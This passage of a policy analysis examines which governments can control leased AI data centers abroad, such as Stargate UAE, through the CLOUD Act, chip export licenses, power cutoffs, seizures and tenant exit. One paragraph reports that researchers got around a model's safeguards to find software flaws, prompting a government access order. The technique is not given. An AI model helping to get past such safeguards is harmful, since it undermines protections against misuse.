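| Stargate UK, as planned | Britain | Britain (Nscale) | United States (OpenAI) |

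The United States can claim jurisdiction at all four sites because every tenant is American. Britain would have had the strongest legal position of any host, with authority over both the site and its operator, but OpenAI paused that project. In Abu Dhabi, the UAE can also claim jurisdiction over G42 because it is an Emirati company. G42 owns the buildings and probably some of the chips.

A company that receives conflicting orders from two governments has to consider what each could do to it. The UAE could fine OpenAI, arrest its local staff or seize what it has in Abu Dhabi. The United States could also fine it, arrest its executives or seize its headquarters and most of its computing. An American lab is therefore likely to obey Washington, whichever government's claim a court might eventually favor. G42 does most of its business in the UAE, so it could easily obey the UAE instead.

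### A data demand that follows the company

The best-known law based on nationality is the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018. It grew out of a drug case in which American investigators obtained a warrant in 2013 for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to produce them, arguing that an American warrant did not apply in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider of communication or cloud services now has to produce data that it possesses or controls, whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

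Investigators still need a warrant, a subpoena or a court order. The provider can ask a judge to cancel the demand if the customer is neither American nor a US resident and complying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia signed the first such agreements. Without an agreement, American judges can weigh the two countries' interests under older case law.

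Abu Dhabi's government, for example, is piloting a system that uses OpenAI's models to check food import permits. If an American prosecutor suspected an importer of evading sanctions, a court could order OpenAI to produce any permit files it kept, even if they had never left the UAE. The order would yield little if OpenAI deleted each file after processing it, or if only the Emirati government held the encryption keys to the stored copies. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data.

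In June 2025, French senators asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He said under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened. Richardson and colleagues note that Chinese authorities have similar legal powers, so a government that moves its records from Microsoft to Alibaba exposes them to Chinese demands instead of American ones.

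The CLOUD Act gives the US government a way to inspect data but no power to stop a training run or choose what a lab trains. It also adds little to the government's power over the labs, because US courts could already order an American company to produce its own documents from abroad. At a leased site, the act matters most for the host country's citizens and ministries, whose records a foreign company may be processing.

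### How much of the world's computing Washington can claim

In an August 2025 study, Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how often an operator's nationality gives a foreign government such a claim. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, then reviewed the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, worth about $360 billion.

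The researchers began with a list of well-known cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, that they treated as operators by default. They then checked each case and removed companies that had supplied only hardware or money. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
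|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, including many of the most expensive. Norway and Saudi Arabia were among only five countries with both American and Chinese operators.

To estimate Washington's worldwide reach, the researchers added the computing inside the United States to the part outside it that American companies operate. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put the American share of world capacity at 54 percent. That leaves 46 percent abroad, with American operators running 48 percent of it by value:

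0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The United States might therefore have a legal claim on about 76 percent of the world's computing, or 80 percent if the calculation uses the 56 percent figure for AI projects.

Both numbers are rough. The calculation counts none of the 36 percent of investment with no known operator as American-run. If American companies ran about three-quarters of it, as they do where the operator is known, the total would be nearly 90 percent. Projects in China, however, are hard to find from public sources, and the researchers warn that missing them could make their estimate too high. Synergy's figure covers only the largest cloud companies' data centers.

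Epoch AI's more recent figures place 72 percent of AI computing in the United States and 18 percent outside both the United States and China. If American companies run none of the computing in China and 56 percent of the computing in other countries, Washington can reach about 82 percent of the total, which is similar to the earlier estimate.

The study overstates the share of investment outside the United States that foreign companies operate. Its figure of about 53 percent adds the American 48 percent to the Chinese 5 percent, but most of that Chinese share is inside China, where the companies are domestic. Chinese companies operate only 1 percent in other countries, so the foreign total should be 49 percent, and the domestic total about 15 percent instead of 11.

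The data are also old for this subject. Collection ended before Stargate began, and the $30 billion that Reuters reported for the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would equal a twelfth of all the investment in the dataset.

#### Where Stargate UAE would fall

The 2025 launch announcement named OpenAI and Oracle as the operators of Stargate UAE. If that is still accurate, Stargate UAE is American-operated under the study's rule. Oracle is on the default list, but it would be removed if its only role were to buy the chips or help pay for them.

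There is little public evidence about Oracle's role. According to The National, G42 listed Oracle in November 2025 among the companies building the cluster, which could mean anything from running a cloud service to paying for servers. If Oracle is only a supplier, whether the site counts as domestic depends on OpenAI, which is not on the default list. OpenAI would count as an operator if its own staff ran the machines. If it only used them, G42 would be the only operator left, and the site would count as domestic.

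Adding this one project's $30 billion to the dataset would raise the American share of investment from 48 to 52 percent if the site counts as American-operated. If it counts as domestic, the American share would fall to 44 percent and the domestic share would rise from 11 to 18 percent.

Washington's authority over OpenAI varies much less than these figures, because OpenAI has to obey American law as a tenant, whoever operates the data center. But if Oracle were involved, American officials could ask a second American company how much computing OpenAI was using, and for how long. If G42 ran everything, they would have to rely on OpenAI's own account, reports required by the chip licenses, or the Emiratis.

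### Licenses that follow the chips

Under the Export Administration Regulations, an advanced chip remains subject to American export controls after it leaves the United States, regardless of where the data center is or who runs it. Sending the chip from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and passing it to another company in the same country is an "in-country transfer". Either can require a new license, even if every company involved is foreign.

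Most of Nvidia's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan and might never enter the United States. American export controls still cover them under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. Cremean (2026) identifies this rule as one of two main ways American export law reaches overseas. The other is a set of catch-all controls, which depend on who will use a product and for what.

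Whether a shipment needs a license depends largely on its destination. Before 2025, advanced chips needed a license to go to China, the Gulf and other countries on American lists of security concerns, but not to Norway, Portugal or Britain. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the requirement to the whole world. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the extension. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains that the administration promised a replacement but had issued none a year later. The Government Accountability Office then found that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule that the administration should have submitted to Congress.

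#### The Gulf approvals and their conditions

The United States issued the Gulf licenses under this unsettled system. Bloomberg reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the October 2025 licenses for Oracle and other American customers under the agreement the two governments had reached in May. The November licenses for G42 and Humain each covered computing power equivalent to 35,000 GB300 chips, so a company that chose weaker chips could buy more of them.

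The November approvals depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the Commerce Department did not list them. It said only that BIS was discussing the requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance. So the public knows that G42 must report something to Washington, but not whether American inspectors may enter the buildings, which customers G42 may serve or what happens to the chips if it breaks the terms. Neither government has said whether there is a condition on training, which would directly affect control over frontier AI.

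It's also hard to tell how strong a threat the licenses are without seeing their text. Washington can easily refuse the next shipment, because those chips are still outside the UAE, but it would need the Emirati authorities' cooperation to recover chips already installed in Abu Dhabi. It could instead penalize G42 or cut it off from future American technology, which would hurt the company because it needs new chips every few years.

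#### The November 2026 rule

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies still needed a license, even if the companies' data centers were outside China. But a Chinese lab could avoid this requirement by renting computing from someone else's data center. The rule that took effect on November 19 restricts such rentals. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from evading existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries.

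Suppliers now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, or 0.3 percent of Stargate UAE's first phase. The rule adds up the computing of data centers that share work over a network, so companies cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

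The rule also applies to chips already abroad. Morrison Foerster explains that it covers later changes in use, even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. If G42 owned 10,000 chips in Abu Dhabi and wanted to switch them from an American customer to a Chinese lab, it could need Washington's permission. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or risk restrictions on future exports.

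The law firm calls some of the government's statements about earlier deployments contestable. But the rule shows that Washington is willing to claim authority over machines abroad that it doesn't own, based on who uses them.

The same rule relaxed the American claim elsewhere by formally abolishing most of the AI Diffusion Rule. License requirements now apply only to certain groups of countries and to five countries the rule added, including Malaysia and Brazil. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have long been in one of those groups, although Washington's easing of restrictions on the UAE in July 2026 may have changed how the requirement applies there. Norway, Portugal and Britain are in none of them. Microsoft can therefore normally have chips delivered to Narvik or Sines without a license, and Washington's main control over those sites is through Microsoft.

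If a leased site has an American tenant, these rules restrict replacing that tenant far more than they restrict the tenant itself. The November rule's controls on data centers do not limit what OpenAI may train.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The Commerce Department used the same regulations for its June 2026 order against Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) treats the administration's approach to frontier models as a de facto licensing system. Anthropic's experience is the clearest evidence for that view.

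Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12 it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

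The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing, had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, found the same flaws. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that this made the controls hard to sustain.

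On June 26 Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The first were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while Anthropic's international partners had to wait. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days by Axios' count (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised American officials earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for government tests. It announced no comparable promises to any other government.

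#### Was using the model an export?

The letter was what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the government privately tells a company that a particular transaction now needs a license. Commerce had often used such letters to control chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the method familiar but this order's breadth unprecedented, because it barred foreign nationals everywhere.

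The letter's legal basis was weak in at least two ways. It cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and another to prevent exports for military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person worldwide. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked it.

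Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly objects that someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets back an answer, not the model's weights or code. Commerce might reply that a foreign lab could copy some of the model's abilities by collecting enough answers and training on them. The essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the regulations don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of its source code.

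No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The legal doubts are smaller for a leased site than for a chatbot. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to copy the model's weights onto machines there, and according to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. An order forbidding that transfer would look much more like ordinary export control than the June order did.

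Weights that a lab produces abroad are a harder case. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States claimed authority over some weights trained abroad on advanced American chips, but that claim depended on an export category for weights that the November 2026 rule abolished. The government could try sending another letter, or rely on the lab's nationality. Even so, a lab that trained in Abu Dhabi might face fewer American export restrictions on its weights than one that trained in Texas and then sent the weights overseas.

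#### What the order proved

The June order showed that Washington could remove a leading model from every country within hours by writing to its developer, wherever the servers were.

The order worked because Anthropic is an American company, controlled access to its models and chose to obey. Washington would have had more trouble with a foreign developer or a model that anyone could download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them.

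The June order did not restrict training, but a similar order could disrupt a training run by barring foreign researchers from the model they were developing. At a site abroad, it could also prevent the lab from sending the weights it needed to start the run. But Commerce has not tried this in any publicly known case, and a lab with a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars would have more reason to go to court than Anthropic had over 18 days of lost access.

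The threat has already affected another lab, OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch in July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. A June 2 executive order had stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. The think tank, where Conner leads technology policy, argues that the export controls on Anthropic made the supposedly voluntary process hard to refuse.

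The administration has not published its framework for these reviews, and Conner notes that it's unclear whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Washington might be able to forbid a host government from testing a model before it runs on local machines.

### What the host's law can demand

A host's strongest legal power is over construction. About 12 percent of the projects in Richardson and colleagues' dataset had suffered delays, cancellations or other major setbacks. The two most common kinds of cause were political and regulatory problems in the host country and shortages of money, energy, skilled workers or chips. A quarter of the Dutch projects ran into trouble, largely over environmental rules, as did 30 percent of those in Malaysia. These cases show that a host can stop a project that foreign companies want, although the governments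 were not trying to influence frontier AI.

Host countries can also regulate a data center after it opens. Norway has required operators to register with its communications authority since 2025, and in June of that year its government announced plans for a temporary ban on new data centers that mine cryptocurrency with the most power-intensive methods. If Norway can ban one use of computing because it takes too much electricity for too little benefit, it can ban or license another. A Norwegian law could require anyone training a large model in Narvik to report the training run, or even to test the model first.

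Such a law would be easier to write than to enforce, since the lab could move the run or describe it as something else. The European Union's AI Act doesn't solve this problem because it generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Microsoft could therefore train a model in Sines without the Act governing most of the work. The Act's main duties begin when the developer offers the model in Europe, so hosting the machines gives Portugal almost no additional power under it.

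European data protection law, which applies in Norway as well as Portugal, gives hosts more protection against foreign demands. It doesn't recognize a foreign court's order to hand over personal data unless an international agreement supports the order. An American company that receives a CLOUD Act demand for data in Narvik could therefore break Norwegian law by complying, unless it found another legal ground for the transfer. The law protects the people whose data is in Narvik but doesn't give Norway access to the model.

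Britain has tried to get similar access to phone data. In early 2025, news organizations reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into its users' encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers instead of building one, and that August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. British officials reportedly tried again with a narrower order covering only British users. Apple was willing to make its local product worse, and its home government supported its resistance. A lab ordered to open its weights to inspectors would probably respond similarly, by deleting them from the site.

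Britain has got further through cooperation. Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Britain had no Stargate-style data center deal with Anthropic, but it had skilled testers whose findings the lab wanted. Nothing in the published terms of the leased sites comes as close to the say over safety that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect hosts to gain.

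Some hosts may give up part of their legal authority over machines on their soil to attract tenants. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let certain data centers in the kingdom operate under another country's law, an arrangement known as a "data embassy". Estonia already keeps backups of government records in Luxembourg on similar terms. The Saudi draft would make foreign customers less worried about the kingdom's courts and officials.

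## Who can switch off, seize or leave

A treaty can put a data center under another country's law, but the electricity still comes through the host's grid. Some powers over a leased site don't require a court. The host can cut the site off or seize its machines, the tenant can stop using it, and a hostile state can bomb it. None of these acts determines what a lab trains, and they matter for frontier training only if the threat of one is serious enough to change the lab's plans.

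### Cutting off a running site

Abu Dhabi could probably disconnect Stargate UAE within a day. Its officials can order state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, so they can also order them to cut one off. Backup generators might keep some machines running for a while, so the government would have to stop fuel deliveries too.

Blocking the data connection would be simpler. The state is the largest shareholder in both of the UAE's main telecom companies. If the companies stopped the site's traffic, the chips would stay on, but OpenAI's staff abroad could not reach them and users would get no answers. Restoring the connection would take minutes and nothing would break, so a government could threaten this more readily than a power cut.

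The UAE government could also apply pressure without admitting it. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full 5 GW campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. On an August afternoon, when air conditioning strains the grid, officials could order the campus to halve its load and blame the heat, and OpenAI might not know whether the shortage was real.

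Governments that have withheld electricity from data centers have mostly refused it to new ones. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm's note to investors, reports that Ireland's regulator stopped new grid connections around Dublin in 2021 and lifted the ban only in December 2025. New sites there must now provide their own generators or batteries. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and has approved few since. Both governments were worried about energy and did not seek a say in what the machines ran. No government is publicly known to have switched off a foreign lab's data center to win a concession, so any estimate of how such a dispute would go rests on assumptions.

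### A three-month cutoff, worked out

The following is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi is full of new chips and running, and that the UAE cuts it off for three months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value the output of 100 MW at nearly $200 million a month, so the lost computing is worth:

2 × $200 million × 3 months = $1.2 billion

The monthly figure is based on rental prices. In May 2026 the cheapest GB200 chip available on demand cost $10.50 an hour, which was rounded to $10, and customers were assumed to use each chip 70 percent of the time. If a lab uses the chips itself, the figure represents what it would have paid to rent the same computing elsewhere. At that price and usage, the loss for the roughly 100,000 chips expected in Abu Dhabi would be somewhat higher, about $1.5 billion. But a customer as large as OpenAI probably pays less than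 the on-demand price, so $1.2 billion is a reasonable round number.

How much the UAE would lose depends on who owns the chips, which is still unclear. Computing equipment accounts for about 80 percent of the site's $7.6 billion cost, leaving about $1.5 billion for the buildings and power systems. The table assumes that G42 charges annual rent equal to 15 percent of that $1.5 billion, and that OpenAI stops paying when the machines stop.

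It also includes the rest of the project. Epoch AI puts the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion, so about $30 billion has yet to be spent. If the project ended, the UAE would keep whatever part of that it had planned to spend. It would lose the profit, assumed here to be 10 percent a year for four years, beyond what the money could earn elsewhere.

| | Oracle owns the chips | G42 owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
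| G42's lost rent | About $60 million | Up to $1.2 billion |
| Oracle's lost rent | About $1.1 billion | None |
| OpenAI's loss | Use of about 100,000 chips, and any delay to its work | The same |
| Emirati money still to go into the project | About $6 billion | About $30 billion |
| Emirati profit at risk | About $2.4 billion | About $12 billion |

With Oracle as the chip owner, G42 would give up only $60 million in rent by withholding the computing, a twentieth of the computing's value. The larger cost is the risk to the rest of the project. If the UAE thought there was an even chance that its partners would abandon the build-out, its expected loss would be about $1.26 billion, slightly more than the value of the computing it withheld.

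If G42 owns the chips, the rent it would lose by switching them off is alone about as large as the damage the shutdown would cause. Owning the hardware therefore makes a host less willing to switch it off, but also makes it easier for the host to keep.

Some of the UAE's losses are hard to price. Washington could refuse licenses for later chips, and the first phase will need replacements within about four years. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, so it could not quickly turn to a Chinese supplier. It also promised to invest in Stargate's American sites, and Washington could freeze that money.

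#### What changes the balance

OpenAI's loss depends most on its spare capacity. The first phase would add less than 4 percent to its computing, and $1.2 billion is about 2.4 percent of what it planned to spend on computing in 2026. If it had idle chips elsewhere, it could move the work and lose little. But labs are short of computing, so OpenAI would more likely have to take chips from other work. It would presumably start with its least urgent experiments, so it would lose less per chip-hour than the average chip-hour is worth.

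A training run would be more exposed than ordinary service only if the lab were careless. Labs save a copy of a run's progress at intervals so that they can restart it after a fault. For a model with a trillion weights, that copy might take up 15 terabytes, which a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second could send abroad in 20 minutes. With a copy abroad, OpenAI would lose a few hours of work and have to wait for other machines. If the run were large and no comparable site were free, the wait could last the full three months, and a rival might release a better model in the meantime.

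The UAE's bargaining position would also change as the site grows. At a full gigawatt and the same prices, a three-month cutoff would withhold $6 billion of computing, and the UAE would have no remaining construction to lose. Its position would therefore be strongest just after the last large delivery of chips, then weaken as those chips aged and the next order approached. OpenAI also expects to be much larger by the time the site reaches a gigawatt, so the $6 billion would be a smaller share of its business than it would be today.

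Even at its strongest, a threat of this size can only win concessions that would hurt the lab less than the cutoff. OpenAI might offer Emirati ministries a lower price or more computing to avoid losing $1.2 billion. But it would be very unlikely to give the UAE a veto over its next model, because the whole company depends on that model and a government that succeeded once could make the same threat again.

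### What a seizure would yield

If Oracle owns the chips in Abu Dhabi, the UAE could take them by decree and have guards turn Oracle's staff away. If G42 owns them, no seizure would be needed, because G42 could break its agreement with OpenAI and keep its own chips.

In other Gulf deals, the foreign company may own the building but not the land. Covington's *Tips for US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (2025), another law firm's guide, explains that most data centers in the region rely on long-term rights to use land, and that some areas bar owners from outside the Gulf. If a government canceled such a right, it would also gain the building.

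#### The machines

About 100,000 chips of the planned type would fill some 1,400 liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips each. Brookings notes that an Nvidia H100 is portable enough to smuggle, while some other AI chips are much harder to steal. The racks in Abu Dhabi are heavy and need a hall built to cool them, so if the UAE seized them, it would probably run them in place.

OpenAI and Oracle hold the passwords, but engineers on site could erase the software and install their own. They could then run an openly available model for hospitals, ministries or paying customers. At the rates Carnegie uses, 200 MW of computing would be worth about $4.8 billion in the first year. G42 would struggle to sell much of that abroad because foreign companies would be wary of renting seized chips.

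If the UAE seized the site, it could not count on repairs, software updates or replacements, which depend on Nvidia and on American permission. Breakdowns alone would disable the site slowly. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and nobody could fix them, about 86,000 would still work after three years, and technicians could take parts from the failed racks. The larger problem is that labs elsewhere would have newer chips that did the same work with less electricity. A seized site would therefore be useful in an emergency for a few years, but a poor basis for keeping up with frontier labs.

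#### The model

The machines would contain OpenAI's weights only if OpenAI had stored them there, and OpenAI could keep the encryption keys abroad. While the model runs, its weights are also in the chips' memory, where they may be easier to read, but the chips lose that data when the power fails.

A government that wanted the model would therefore have to take control of the machines while they were running, before OpenAI noticed and shut them down. If it had already cut the power to pressure OpenAI, it would have lost its best chance to get the model.

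Secret theft is a more serious danger than open seizure, because the lab might keep sending new models to a site it still trusted. Yusuf Mahmood, a researcher at RAND, told Transformer that labs should expect it to be "significantly harder" to secure weights abroad. He and the other researchers quoted there were mainly worried about China stealing a model from a Gulf site, but a host's own intelligence service would have easier access to the building. Stolen weights would let the host run that model without permission, but would not give it any influence over the next one.

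#### Treaties and data embassies

Investment treaties give foreign owners some protection. Governments that sign them generally promise not to take an investor's property without compensation, and the investor can bring a claim before an international tribunal. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says tribunals usually award money rather than order the state to return the asset. The firm sells advice on such claims, so it has a reason to stress the risk, but its cases show how slow the remedy can be. In 2011, after local protests, Peru revoked the decree behind a Canadian company's silver mine. In 2017 a tribunal ruled that this was an expropriation. A data center's chips would be obsolete by the end of such a long case.

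The treaties do not reliably deter governments either. Spain cut the payments it had guaranteed to solar and wind investors, and has since faced more than 50 claims worth over $10 billion in total.

An American company in Abu Dhabi would also need an investment treaty that applied to it. The United States had none with the UAE when the Stargate partners signed up in 2025. Oracle could hold its chips through a subsidiary in a country that has one, such as Britain, but it would have to set this up before a dispute was foreseeable. No such treaty would protect G42 from its own government.

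A data embassy is meant to give more protection, because the host agrees in advance to stay out. The model is Estonia's 2017 agreement with Luxembourg. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*, the agreement protects copies of Estonia's land, population and business registers in a data center in Betzdorf, much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. Lawyers from Baker Botts, writing for Bloomberg Law, advise governments to use a binding treaty that gives the facility as much immunity from the host as possible.

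The Gulf states now offer data embassies, which store another country's data under that country's laws. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reports that G42 wants to host them in its data centers. Computer Weekly reports that the UAE has already made agreements with France and Italy. According to EnterpriseAM, the Saudi draft law would give a guest country 120 days to retrieve its data if the agreement ended. A lab could copy its weights out many times over in that period, but its chip supplier would struggle to dismantle 1,400 racks and find another hall for them.

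Nighat (2026), in *Data embassies*, calls the arrangement a bet that "legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control". It depends on a treaty between two governments, on continued trust between them and on the companies that run the equipment. Estonia and Luxembourg are both in the European Union, which gives their agreement legal support that a deal between the UAE and the United States would lack. The criticism is fair, but a treaty would still have some value, because a visit by inspectors that might otherwise pass quietly would become an open breach. A government selling data embassies to other countries would have strong reason to avoid that. Neither the Stargate partners nor the two governments have announced data embassy status for the Abu Dhabi site.

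### Attack from outside

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain and cut their power. Water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Banking, payment services and consumer apps went offline across the region. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* notes that the strikes hit only three of the Gulf's 233 operating data centers, yet an internal memo at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, described its regions in both countries as "hard down".

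More than six months later, AWS gave up on recovering part of its losses. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline and that data stored only in one of the UAE's three zones was gone. A zone is a group of data centers with its own power supply. AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, and that it was replacing the damaged equipment.

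This is the best available evidence of what happens when a foreign tenant suddenly loses a site in the Gulf. Customers with copies elsewhere recovered, but some without them lost their data permanently. An AI lab would have a harder time finding room, because another region's spare capacity can hold a bank's records and software but not the work of 100,000 AI chips.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the site, whose location had not been public, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had been attacked during the war.

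#### The redesign

The revised plan that six people described to Reuters in September would disperse most of the 5 GW campus and protect the first gigawatt from air attack, according to the account in The Straits Times. Officials were also considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The new designs included interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling.

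G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. OpenAI said it was making good progress with the UAE. Neither reply contradicts the report, since a company can keep building the first phase while it redesigns the later ones. Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and dates.

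Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay reduces the value of a 100 MW data center in the United States by about $540 million. If the Emirati sites were worth about as much per megawatt, delaying the other 4 GW by a year would cost more than $21 billion.

Spreading the campus over several sites would make it harder to destroy and would suit inference well, but a large training run needs its chips close together. The plan therefore reduces the chance that the UAE will host the world's largest training runs, unless each new site is very big. The UAE would also have more money in things it cannot move or easily sell, such as tunnels and reinforced halls, so it would need its tenants more.

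The tenant has to rely on governments for protection against attack. Brookings warns that hardening a data center may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones, and that no agreement with a host state can guarantee its physical safety. Even so, Latitude Media reports that a week after the March strikes, Brookfield Asset Management confirmed a $20 billion partnership to build AI infrastructure.

### When the tenant leaves

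A lab can leave most easily before it signs a lease. OpenAI dropped its plans to rent directly in Norway and paused its British project, and neither government could stop it. Leaving becomes more expensive as a project advances, but the host also has more to lose.

| Stage | What the tenant gives up by leaving | What remains in the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement without a lease | Very little | Land, permits and perhaps a grid connection |
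| Lease signed, building unfinished | Possibly a penalty, unless the developer is late | A partly built hall whose lenders were counting on the rent |
| Site running, another company owns the chips | Rent for the remaining term, or a fee for ending it early | A working data center that needs a new customer |
| Site running, tenant owns the chips | The same, plus the cost of moving or selling the chips | An empty hall, once the chips have gone |

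Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton shows that even an anchor tenant can leave when the developer is late. Contracts can also allow an exit after the machines are running, as the 90-day notice clause between Anthropic and SpaceX does. OpenAI's terms in Abu Dhabi are secret, so outsiders don't know whether it could leave as quickly.

A tenant may not need to leave, because it can keep paying rent and still move its important work elsewhere. If OpenAI had promised to pay for 200 MW for ten years, it could keep that promise but run its training in Texas and use the Abu Dhabi site only to answer routine questions. G42 would receive every payment and might not notice the change. This is the hardest power over a leased site for a host to counter, because no announced term requires a lab to do frontier research in the host country.

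OpenAI will soon have much larger data centers it could move to. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that one site in New Mexico will provide 5.1 million H100-equivalents by late 2028, about two and a half times as much computing as the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. Oracle owns the chips at the New Mexico site. If it also owns chips in the UAE, it could try to keep OpenAI as a customer by offering to replace capacity in one country with capacity in the other.

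By contrast, *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that slow permits and crowded grids in the United States are making the Gulf states "increasingly indispensable" to the growth of AI. That would weaken any threat to leave. But Carnegie estimates, leaving out the effects of the war, that a large data center takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 in the United States. Saving two months is worth paying for, but it does not make a host indispensable.

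The shortage of computing also protects the host when a tenant leaves. Other American companies took, or reportedly took, the space that OpenAI passed up in Norway and Britain. G42 could probably find another American customer for a finished data center in 2026, though there would be only a handful of large candidates, and they would all know why the space was empty. If demand for AI computing fell, replacing a tenant would be much harder, and labs cutting costs would have good reason to give up a distant site on Iran's target list before one in Texas.

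## What the host keeps for itself

If OpenAI left Abu Dhabi, G42 would still have two finished buildings and any chips it owned. Whether these gave the UAE any power over AI would depend on what else it had gained by then. A host can reserve some computing for its own use, buy shares in the labs, get better access to their models, or learn enough to train its own. These gains could outlast a lease, and the host can use them without threatening anyone.

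### Reserved computing

The UAE reserves the largest reported share of chips for a local company. Reuters and Bloomberg described the division in May 2025, citing unnamed sources, while the US and the UAE were still negotiating. According to the Reuters report, carried by Malay Mail (2025), G42 would get 100,000 of 500,000 chips a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would divide the rest. The arrangement would run at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, still gave G42's share as a fifth that October, so the division probably survived the negotiations.

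The quota determines who may buy the chips, but not who uses them. G42 said its first license, for up to 35,000 GB300 chips, would speed up Stargate UAE, where OpenAI is the tenant. If G42 installs the chips there, it will own them and collect rent, but OpenAI will decide how they are used until the lease ends.

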